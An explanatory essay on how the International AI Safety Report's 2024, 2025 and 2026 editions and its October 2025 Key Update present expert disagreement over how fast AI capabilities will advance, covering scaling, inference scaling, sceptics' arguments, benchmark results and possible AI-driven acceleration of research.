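# How the International AI Safety Report Described Expert Disagreement on the Pace of AI Progress

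## The report series and how it handles disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of advanced artificial intelligence, written for governments by independent experts. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Each edition covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The editions of May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 all describe disagreement among experts about how fast AI will improve. They present possibilities ranging from slow to very fast progress and endorse none of them.

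### The mandate and the editions

The series began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. Under the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on 2 November, Bengio would chair the work and Britain would supply the staff. The report would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, and it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration, and a UK government press release traces the drafting principles to practice in bodies such as the IPCC.

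Three editions have followed. The Interim Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit, with contributions from 75 experts. The 2025 Report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was the first full edition. It drew on 96 experts and came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2026 Report with guidance from more than 100 experts, in time for the India AI Impact Summit. It was published on 3 February 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Two shorter "key updates" came out between the two full editions. Australia's Department of Industry posted the *Second key update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk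 management, on 25 November 2025.

The editions differ in cut-off date and scope. Writing on the 2025 Report stopped on 5 December 2024, and the 2026 Report uses evidence published before December 2025. The 2026 Report limits its discussion of risk to dangers arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it drops topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 Report covered. It still discusses the pace of AI progress.

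### Who does what

The Chair, Bengio, has the most power. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final decision on scope, content and wording. The writing group drafts the text. For the 2026 Report, it had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The senior advisers are established researchers who guide and comment on the drafts. In 2026 they included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

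Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a member for the Interim Report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined for the 2025 Report. Some members are academics and others are serving officials. The membership has changed slightly. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of July 2025 includes a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 Report. Panel members read drafts and advise the Chair. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

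A secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel and collates its comments. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page, Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

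Bengio excluded AI companies from the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited evidence from them for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of both the 2025 and the 2026 Report. A company that is raising money to build larger models has a stake in how fast readers expect those models to improve, so it matters that reviewers can only comment and the writers decide what to do with the comments. The UK government maintains that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 Report.

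All three editions state that the independent experts writing the report, led by the Chair, had full discretion over its content. Each also carries a disclaimer that the text does not, or does not necessarily, represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. A statement about the pace of progress is therefore the writing team's description of a debate, and individual contributors may disagree with parts of it.

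### The rules on disagreement

The rules that the UK government published on 1 February 2024 require the writers to say clearly where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why" they disagree, and present the debate objectively. The writers therefore cannot just note that opinions differ without giving the reasons. The rules do not require them to count how many experts hold each view or to judge which side has the better case.

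The report is also limited because its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its synthesis is thin where the literature is thin. Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, but only if they are of high quality. The Interim Report's criteria for quality included a clear account of methods and limitations and a fair discussion of possible objections. That edition also stated that in many cases it would not offer a confident view, because scientific consensus on the risks was still forming. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues had loosened the ban on new material somewhat. They worked on new scenarios with the OECD and on new forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects predictions.

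The Chair and secretariat first try to resolve disputes with the panel of government nominees by consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report put these objections on a page headed "Differing views". The only member to use it was Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who objected to the tone and asked for additional topics in future editions.

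Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 Report lists such a page in its contents. The 2025 Report could have included one, because the 2024 rules covered both "iterations" of the first report (the Interim Report and the full edition that followed), and the UK government confirms that the team worked under them. It is less clear whether the 2026 Report could have, since the rules were due for review before any further report. In July 2025, with the second full report under way, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice still stated that "dissenting views can be noted in the report". But the only change logged that month was to the list of panel members, so the sentence may have been left over from the first report. The 2026 Report describes a process in which the writers consider feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", and does not mention printed dissents.

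The missing page is weak evidence that everyone had come to agree, because panel members may have had their objections addressed during drafting or chosen not to make them public. The page was also never open to the writers or senior advisers, whose disagreements could reach readers only through the main text. In the conclusion of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors still differ on how quickly capabilities will improve.

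### The terms of the debate

The reports assess only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess. In the Interim Report, Bengio warns against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future system that would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. ChatGPT is general-purpose AI whether or not it is close to human level.

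"Compute" is short for "computing resources", meaning the chips, software and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models.

Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. The 2025 Report cites estimates that the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the size of their training datasets 2.5-fold a year.

Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more compute on each problem before it answers, for instance by writing out intermediate steps and checking them. This gives developers a second way to improve results besides larger training runs, so if growth in training runs slows, progress in AI capabilities won't necessarily slow as much.

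Statements about the future of AI come in several forms that are easy to confuse. The examples below are invented, and all concern machine translation of books.

- A scenario describes a possible future and gives no probability. "In 2035, AI systems translate most novels unaided, and publishers hire human translators only for poetry." Critics can call a scenario implausible or badly thought out, but it makes no claim that the events will happen.
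- A conditional projection works out what would follow if a present trend continued. "AI systems now translate 20 pages before making a serious error, and the number doubles every year. If that continues, it will reach 640 pages in five years." The arithmetic remains correct even if the doubling stops next month.
- A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or when it will probably happen. "There is a 30% chance that an AI translation will win a major literary prize by 2030." Anyone can later check what happened, and over many such forecasts can tell whether the forecaster's 30% really meant 30%.
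- A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated level. "AI will most likely match professional translators on every kind of text by 2032." Two people can offer different dates simply because they have different levels in mind.

The differences matter most for the 2026 Report, which puts OECD scenarios, experts' forecasts and sentences beginning "If this trend continues" into a single section on capabilities by 2030. Dropping the "if" turns a projection into a forecast that the report never made. The report calls the four scenarios plausible, which rules out very little and gives no basis for assigning each a 25% chance.

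### The evidence dilemma

The pace of AI progress matters for safety because it determines how long governments can safely wait before acting. AI capabilities can change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, a problem the 2025 and 2026 Reports call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, and Bengio and colleagues add that such measures can become entrenched. Waiting for strong evidence, however, may mean acting only after harm has occurred. In the 2025 Report, Bengio warns that waiting could even make mitigation impossible if capabilities and the risks that come with them increase suddenly.

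Suppose researchers need two years to establish whether a certain kind of AI system helps criminals break into computer networks. If progress is slow, the systems they studied will still be in use when the finding appears, and a legislature can act on it with some confidence. If progress is very fast, those systems will have been replaced, and the legislature will have to guess about the new ones. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when progress is slow. Officials who do not know how fast progress will be cannot simply choose the cautious option, because acting early and waiting both carry risks.

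Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Inference scaling weakens such rules because developers can now improve performance by using more compute after training, which the threshold does not count.

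In the 2025 Report, Bengio points to partial solutions such as early warning systems and frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers a measure agreed in advance. Other frameworks require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. These arrangements let governments and companies prepare without first deciding how fast AI will advance, but they work only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

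The 2025 Report was finished in December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before the Report was published the following month. o3 did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including an abstract reasoning test on which many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought such a performance out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front of the Report saying that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate" and that readers should read the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

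## What the experts disagreed about

Experts who disagree about the pace of AI progress may differ on whether developers will keep increasing compute and data, whether doing so will remove the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, or whether AI will speed up AI research. Each edition covers all three questions in a single section on future capabilities and summarizes them as one uncertainty about speed. But an expert can be hopeful about one and doubtful about another. For example, someone may think that larger models would keep getting better but still expect slow progress because they think investors will stop funding them.

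### Will resources keep growing?

The 2025 Report concluded that developers could probably keep scaling up training at the recent pace until 2030, and the 2026 Report reached much the same conclusion. Much of the disagreement about this decade is therefore about money. According to the 2026 Report, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If these investments do not bring in enough revenue, companies may cut back sharply.

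A cut would matter because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, a pattern that Bengio describes for both training and inference. Every tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is a starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. When compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If growth fell to twofold a year, it would take about 40 months, and progress from added compute would be half as fast. An expert can therefore predict a slowdown while still accepting that the formula holds.

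Investment also depends on whether better scores make a model worth more to customers. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as past trends predicted. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that further scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return.

### The case that scaling and refinement are enough

In the Interim Report, Bengio describes researchers who think that much more compute, "and perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", could lead to AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. In the 2025 Report he adds the refining and combining of existing techniques. Even the optimists, as the reports present them, do not rely on compute alone. Their argument has four steps:

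- Performance improves predictably with scale. Researchers have measured how a language model's errors in predicting the next word shrink as developers add compute and data. These relationships, known as scaling laws, have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute.
- Better prediction brings broader ability. A model that gets better at predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook has, in effect, become better at some chemistry. Scores on MMLU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, have risen as models have grown.
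- Scale and refinement have already overcome limits that once looked serious. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, could rarely write a coherent paragraph. On MATH, a set of problems ranging from primary school to competition level, AI systems scored around 5% in 2021 and 94.8% three years later.
- Human ability is not a natural ceiling. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, point out that AI already surpasses people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. They see "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at human level.

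The evidence for scaling laws is strong, but they are observed regularities, and nobody can guarantee they will hold beyond the range researchers have tested. In late 2024, news outlets reported that scaling laws had begun to fail. Bengio replied in the 2025 Report that no one had established this scientifically.

The link between better prediction and broader ability is weaker. Overall scores rise smoothly, but particular skills may appear suddenly or get worse for a while. In one experiment that Bengio cites, researchers asked models to complete a common phrase with a new ending. Larger models were more likely to fail because they reproduced the ending they had memorised. Some of these declines reverse in even larger models, so they are not clear evidence of a permanent limit.

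Sceptics most dispute the inference that scaling will keep working because it has worked so far. That inference depends on the remaining weaknesses being the same kind as those that scaling removed.

Both early editions cite "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, as their source for this optimistic view. The paper is more cautious. Bengio and his colleagues write that current systems "still lack important capabilities" and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them. They ask readers to take seriously the possibility of highly powerful AI within this decade or the next, and they expect better algorithms to contribute as well as larger training runs. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out fast progress, but it does not show that existing methods will reach human level. Bengio also chaired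 the report, so he was describing a debate in which he had already taken part. His co-authors on the paper included Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead for both early editions, and several of the report's senior advisers.

### The case that breakthroughs are needed

The Interim Report lists four abilities that sceptics think deep learning, the method behind all current general-purpose AI, fails to produce. Causal reasoning means telling causes from associations, such as knowing that open umbrellas do not cause rain. Abstraction from limited data means learning a general rule from two or three examples. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words, for instance that a cup with a hole in it will not hold tea. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets a person predict where a glass will land if it slides off a table.

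From there the argument runs as follows:

- Current systems lack these abilities, or have only weak versions of them.
- High test scores do not prove otherwise, because a system can often get the right answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
- More compute and data will not supply what is missing.
- The breakthroughs that could supply it are rare, and developers may need years to put them to use.

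Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives the fullest defence of the claim about test scores in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes "shortcut learning", in which a system picks up statistical patterns that happen to lead to correct answers. She adds that the names of tests mislead people. A program that beats humans on a "reading comprehension" dataset has mastered a narrow exercise and may still be far worse than people at understanding what it reads.

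She also criticizes the habit of treating each success as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. If he is right, nobody can tell from rising test scores how far AI still is from general intelligence.

Mitchell supports her case with the history of the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Periods of similar confidence in the 1960s and 1980s ended in disappointment and lost funding. This history is a reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but it is weaker evidence about deep learning because, by Mitchell's own account, neural networks could not scale up to complex problems in the 1980s and 1990s and began to do so around 2010.

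Both early editions cite Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, as evidence of a missing ability. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With up to three guesses per puzzle, people solved 91% and GPT-4 solved 33%.

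This was a large gap on puzzles that most people find easy. In the Interim Report, Bengio cites this study and Mitchell's 2021 paper among the sources for the view that scaling alone cannot resolve such shortcomings. The sceptics' case depends most on that view, but these two works do not establish it. The 2023 study measured one generation of models, and Mitchell and colleagues noted that other prompts or ways of presenting the puzzles might raise the scores. In 2021 Mitchell called it "still a matter of debate" whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding.

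The early editions give plausible reasons why breakthroughs are rare, but little data. In the 2025 Report, Bengio notes that past test results suggest sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot rule them out. A new method must work well on existing chips and fit the software and habits that developers have built around older methods. Some methods show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so a small trial may not show how good a method is. For these reasons, he writes, progress that depends on a major breakthrough could take many years.

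### Are the two views compatible?

After presenting both sides in the Interim Report, Bengio remarks that the two views are "not necessarily incompatible". He explains that AI systems reason less well than most people but improve with each generation, while researchers are looking for ways to add analytical reasoning and the ability to act autonomously.

The two sides' claims about current systems are compatible, because a system can fall short on common sense and still have more of it than last year's system. They might also agree about the future if the missing ideas turn out to be modest. The Interim Report does not distinguish the "moderate conceptual innovations" that optimists allow for from the "significant conceptual breakthroughs" that sceptics think are needed.

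The central predictions do conflict, however. One is that developers can reach human level on most cognitive tasks by enlarging and refining their current systems, and the other is that they can't. The corresponding passage of the 2025 Report omits the remark about compatibility and uses the phrase "substantial disagreement".

Another reason a person's answer does not settle how fast they expect AI to improve is that the argument is about whether existing methods can reach human level at all. One researcher may believe that deep learning will improve very quickly but stall short of human level. Another may believe that scaling will reach human level, but only after decades. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking in the next three years might have more reason to prepare if the first researcher is right.

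### How inference scaling changed the argument

In September 2024, between the report's first two editions, OpenAI released o1, a model that relies on inference scaling. It had learned largely from its own earlier attempts, by analysing which lines of reasoning succeeded and which failed. A preview version scored 70%, about the same as experts, on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people without a doctorate in the relevant field cannot reliably answer even with internet access. GPT-4 had scored 33% in June 2023, and GPT-4o had scored 49% in May 2024.

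Weak reasoning had been one of the sceptics' main complaints, but models' reasoning then improved greatly within a few months. Optimists also gained an answer to the worry that ever larger training runs would bring diminishing gains. After describing the sceptics' case in the 2025 Report, Bengio presents o1 as a potentially more effective form of scaling that could overcome earlier limitations. He repeated the point in his note on o3.

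Both sides can cite o1 as support. Optimists can call it a refinement, since OpenAI took a familiar kind of model, trained it on its own reasoning and gave it more time. Sceptics can reply that larger training runs had not been enough and that a new idea was needed, as critics of scaling had predicted. But if o1 counts as a breakthrough, it did not take many years to apply. By February 2026, reasoning systems were mainstream and several developers had adopted inference scaling, according to Bengio and colleagues.

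The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can then train the model on its results from millions of problems. But in medical research, checking an answer may take an experiment lasting months or years. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence for the new techniques still came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would carry over to other fields.

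### How experts can agree on the results and differ on the speed

A later test on ConceptARC shows how two people can accept the same data and make different forecasts. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models. With the grids written out as numbers, o3 solved 77.1% on a single attempt, while people solved 73%. GPT-4 had solved 33% with three attempts, so the improvement was larger than the gap between 33% and 77.1%.

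The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the colour numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the middle colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose a colour by how often it appeared and where its number came in order, and got the right answer by luck.

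Overall, the best models captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did. When given pictures instead of numbers, o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles at the same level of effort, or 29.2% when it could write and run code. But a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures were still correct, so the scores understated their ability to abstract.

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Omar, accept all these numbers. Ruth sees a rise from 33% to above the human score in about two years. She regards odd but workable rules as a minor flaw and attributes the failures with pictures to weak visual perception, which more training on images should improve. She expects rapid progress on most cognitive tasks. Omar thinks a system that relies on arbitrary colour numbers will fail as soon as someone changes the numbering. He expects test scores to keep rising but progress in unfamiliar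 situations to lag well behind.

To settle their argument, Ruth and Omar would need tests in which shortcuts lead to wrong answers, or evidence from unfamiliar work outside the laboratory. Another ConceptARC score would not be enough. Even with better evidence, they might measure progress against different goals, since Ruth could be thinking of office work and Omar of everything a person can do.

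Beger and colleagues give Omar limited support. They used only one benchmark, had to judge for themselves which rules counted as intended, and did not test o3 at its highest effort setting. The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its answer, although the rules and answers matched in over 90% of the cases they examined.

### Which sceptical claims have held up

The case that AI systems mostly repeat memorised answers is now much weaker. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI, the best systems scored under 2% when the test appeared in 2024, and GPT-5 later reached about 25%. Models cannot have memorised the solutions to these problems, because nobody had published them. Bengio observes in the 2025 Report that the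 same model can still both memorise and reason, and he cites a study in which adding obviously irrelevant sentences to simple word problems cut the accuracy of o1's preview version by 17.5%.

The new ConceptARC results also make it hard to maintain that these systems cannot form abstractions from a few examples. It is still defensible to say, more narrowly, that they often form different abstractions from the ones people use, and that a high score can hide this.

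Success in mathematics is weaker evidence against Mitchell's position than it may seem. In 2021 Mitchell listed solving complex mathematical problems among the things that are hard for people but relatively easy for machines. She argued that the difficult part for machines was what people do without thinking, such as making sense of what they see or walking along a crowded pavement. The weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues recorded at the end of 2025 partly fit this pattern. AI systems had trouble counting objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space, and robots struggled with unusual shapes and unexpected events.

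Long tasks are a weaker example for the sceptics. In late 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that took a person just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The length of task they could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months, so those figures would soon be out of date.

Causal reasoning and common sense are harder to assess. The 2026 Report's section on current limitations has headings for reliability, long tasks, the physical world, and uneven performance across languages and cultures, but none for causal reasoning or common sense. This choice of categories makes the weaknesses easier to measure, but it leaves open whether systems have acquired these deeper abilities or have merely learned to perform tasks without them.

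The reports rarely name the people who hold either position, so readers have to find them in the references. On the sceptical side, the early editions cite Mitchell, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, and Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, who wrote a popular book on cause and effect. All of those works appeared before o1, so the 2025 Report relies on criticisms of older systems to describe scepticism about current AI. Of the people cited, Mitchell most clearly represents the sceptical position today, because she has since tested newer models and still warns against mistaking test scores for understanding.

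On the optimistic side, Bengio and Hinton argued that rapid progress was possible, and Bengio's note of January 2025 shows him becoming more open to it. The major AI companies have gone further, committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres on the bet that more compute will continue to improve AI.

### Will AI speed up AI research?

The Interim Report gave four sentences to the possibility that AI could speed up AI research, at the end of its section on algorithms. It noted that developers were using language models to write code, improve prompts and select training data, and that the effect on progress was becoming harder to predict. The 2025 Report gave the subject its own heading and warned that it "has received little study". The 2026 Report treated it as the main route to very fast progress, and its executive summary gave it as the only example of how progress could "accelerate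 dramatically".

The argument for acceleration is that AI can increasingly do AI research, so each improved system helps researchers build a better one. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and each improvement cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The following ones take 9 months, then less than 7, then about 5, and in theory an endless series of improvements fits into four years. But if each improvement is also a third harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel out and every improvement takes 12 months. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and the 2026 Report describes the evidence on such feedback as minimal.

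Faster programming also does not shorten every part of research. If coding takes up 60% of a hypothetical project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.2 times faster, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Even instant coding would make the project no more than 2.5 times faster. Bengio and colleagues identify real delays that faster coding does not remove. Researchers have to deal with unclear goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm works. Large experiments also need chips, which an AI programmer cannot make run faster.

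The evidence available to the 2026 Report was mixed. In one study, AI agents did better than human experts on AI research engineering tasks when both had two hours, and worse when both had eight. Another found that experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Neither study measured how much sooner AI assistance lets a laboratory finish a better model, which is what governments most need to know. Forecasters quoted in the report thought a sharp acceleration was possible but unlikely.

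Someone who thinks that scaling will fail could still expect rapid progress if AI helped researchers find the missing breakthroughs. AI would then have to contribute new concepts as well as speed up engineering. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have already discovered algorithms that are more efficient than long-standing human designs. They add that such advances often depend less on the power of the latest models than on how people combine them with other tools.

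## How the stated range of views changed from 2024 to 2026

Each edition summarizes the arguments about scaling, breakthroughs and automated research in a few words about speed. The choice of words matters because an official who reads only the executive summary will learn little else about the debate. The table lists the main terms of each range.

| Edition | Period | Slow end | Middle | Fast end | Presented as |
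|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | "near future" | "slowdown" or "slowly" | "rapidly" | "extremely rapid progress" | What experts think |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | "coming months and years" | "slowly" | "rapidly" | "extremely rapidly" | What experts think and evidence supports |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | "between now and 2030" | "slow or plateau" | "continue at current rates" | "accelerate dramatically" | What is plausible |

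### From the Interim Report to the 2025 Report

The Interim Report describes the range of views in two ways. In the highlights at the front, Bengio writes that some experts consider a slowdown "by far most likely", while others consider extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". In the longer summary, he writes that experts "variously support the possibility" that AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, but he doesn't say how likely they think each speed is.

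The highlights are more informative because they show how confident some of the sceptics were. But the comparison is uneven, since the sceptics think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, whereas the other group includes people who think extremely rapid progress is merely possible. A researcher who gives a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance would belong to both groups.

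The 2025 Report kept the sentence about three speeds word for word but dropped the sentence about likelihood from the summaries. According to the key findings, further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The range was about as wide as before, but the summaries no longer mentioned that some experts strongly expected a slowdown.

In the section on future capabilities, Bengio also made the new claim that expert opinions and the available evidence "support each of these trajectories", and that policymakers would need to account for all of them. "Support" must have a weak meaning here, because three incompatible futures cannot all be likely. The section gives some evidence for each path, but that evidence does not establish how likely each one is. Possible shortages of data, chips, money and electricity point towards slow progress, and the steady growth of training compute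 points towards rapid progress. The success of AI agents on short research engineering tasks is a reason to take extremely rapid progress seriously.

### The Chair's note on o3

After OpenAI announced o3, Bengio added a two-page note to the 2025 Report, in which he used the model's test scores to assess the pace of progress. The model had outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the hardest tests, and he saw this as a sign of what inference scaling might achieve.

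The method makes a model more expensive to use because the model spends more compute on each problem. But Bengio took R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were succeeding in lowering these costs. Developers might therefore be able to make further advances with the method. He concluded that the pace of AI progress could stay high or increase, and that researchers needed to understand how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development.

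Bengio also noted that the figures were early results OpenAI had chosen to share, and that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, especially on open-ended tasks. Better programming and scientific reasoning could make cyber and biological attacks easier, he wrote, but could also help people defend against misuse. He also saw possible consequences for jobs, energy use and the risk of losing control of AI. Nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks, and he called for evidence on safety within weeks and months.

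The edition kept its original range, "anything from slow to extremely rapid". A footnote to those words refers readers to the note, which added late evidence for the faster part of the range. Bengio did not write that slow progress had become unlikely, and one company's test scores could not have shown that it had.

o3's abstract reasoning result surprised Bengio, who observes in both early editions that progress had often surpassed experts' expectations on some measures. Such cases are a reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular test will stay unsolved for years. They are weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress, because a model can beat expectations on a test without becoming equally useful at work.

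### Severe risks: decades away or a few years?

Experts who disagree about the pace of progress often disagree about when AI could become dangerous. In the 2025 Report, Bengio lists large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control of AI as risks for which evidence was gradually emerging. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within the next few years.

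Disagreement about pace explains only part of this gap. In the Interim Report, Bengio writes that views on these risks also depend on what people expect society to do about them and how well they expect it to work. Suppose two experts agree that by 2028 AI will give expert-level advice on growing a dangerous virus. One expects an attack within a year or two of that. The other expects governments to control access to the necessary materials, and thinks most would-be attackers will lack the practical skill anyway. Despite agreeing about AI progress, they could differ by decades on when an attack will happen.

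Bengio reports in the 2025 Report that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the possible harm severe enough to deserve attention. He does not say how large each group was.

The executive summary of the 2026 Report omits the contrast between decades and years. In it, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by evidence into those already causing documented harm and those that remain uncertain but could be severe.

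### The Key Update of October 2025

In October 2025, nine months after the 2025 Report, the UK government published the team's first Key Update. Bengio writes in the foreword that an annual report could no longer keep up with the field, because important changes can happen within months or even weeks.

The report supported this with test results. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote in over 100 subjects. Models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best models answered about 26% correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score rose from near zero at the start of 2024 to about 40% late that year and over 60% in 2025. The length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from 18 minutes to more than two hours in about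 a year.

The International AI Safety Report attributed these gains mainly to training models to reason step by step and to inference scaling, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from building larger models. But developers kept building larger models, and the four largest training runs on record all produced models published in 2025.

The Key Update also contains evidence that test scores exaggerated the pace. In one study, reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Another found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests, which suggests they had memorised some of it. Without outside tools, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on a newer programming test designed to prevent memorisation.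 Success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low, and overall figures for jobs and wages had hardly changed.

On the day the Key Update came out, its chair and lead writers went further in their own names. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". They gave no number or date for this forecast. They based it on the year's gains, which had largely not required larger training runs. This suggested to them that there were more clever techniques to discover.

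The inference is reasonable but not strong. A new technique may bring easy gains that soon run out, and one good year is not enough to tell whether another technique will follow. The forecast is also modest, since even slow improvement would make it true. Later in the article, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a wide range of futures was possible and that in many of them AI would keep advancing rapidly.

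Bengio similarly said that capabilities had evolved "rapidly and consistently" since January, as quoted in PR Newswire's press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

### What changed in the 2026 Report

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave the range an end date, writing that progress between then and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

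The word "plateau" extended the range downwards, because slow progress still adds up over several years, whereas on a plateau AI systems in 2030 would be little better than those of 2025. The word more likely came from the scenarios that the OECD developed for the 2026 Report than from growing doubt among the writers. In those scenarios progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the summary has the same sequence with the two slowest outcomes merged. Growing doubt also seems unlikely because the same paragraph of the summary describes current trends as "consistent with continued improvement", and the estimate of growth in training compute had risen from about fourfold a year in the early editions to about fivefold.

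In the middle of the range, "continue at current rates" replaced "rapidly". The two phrases may describe much the same future, because the current rate was rapid, but the new one gives readers a baseline and "rapidly" does not. The slow ends of the 2025 and 2026 ranges are therefore not equivalent. AI that improved at two-thirds of its 2025 rate would count as slowing down in the 2026 Report, though many people would still call its progress rapid.

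The summary also stopped attributing the range to experts. The 2024 and 2025 summaries said that experts supported different possibilities, while the 2026 summary described the possibilities as plausible. Someone could check what experts believe by asking them, but plausibility is harder to check because it depends on how unlikely an outcome must be for the report to exclude it.

This change applies to the summary, not the whole edition. In the section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues still describe what different experts expect and write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

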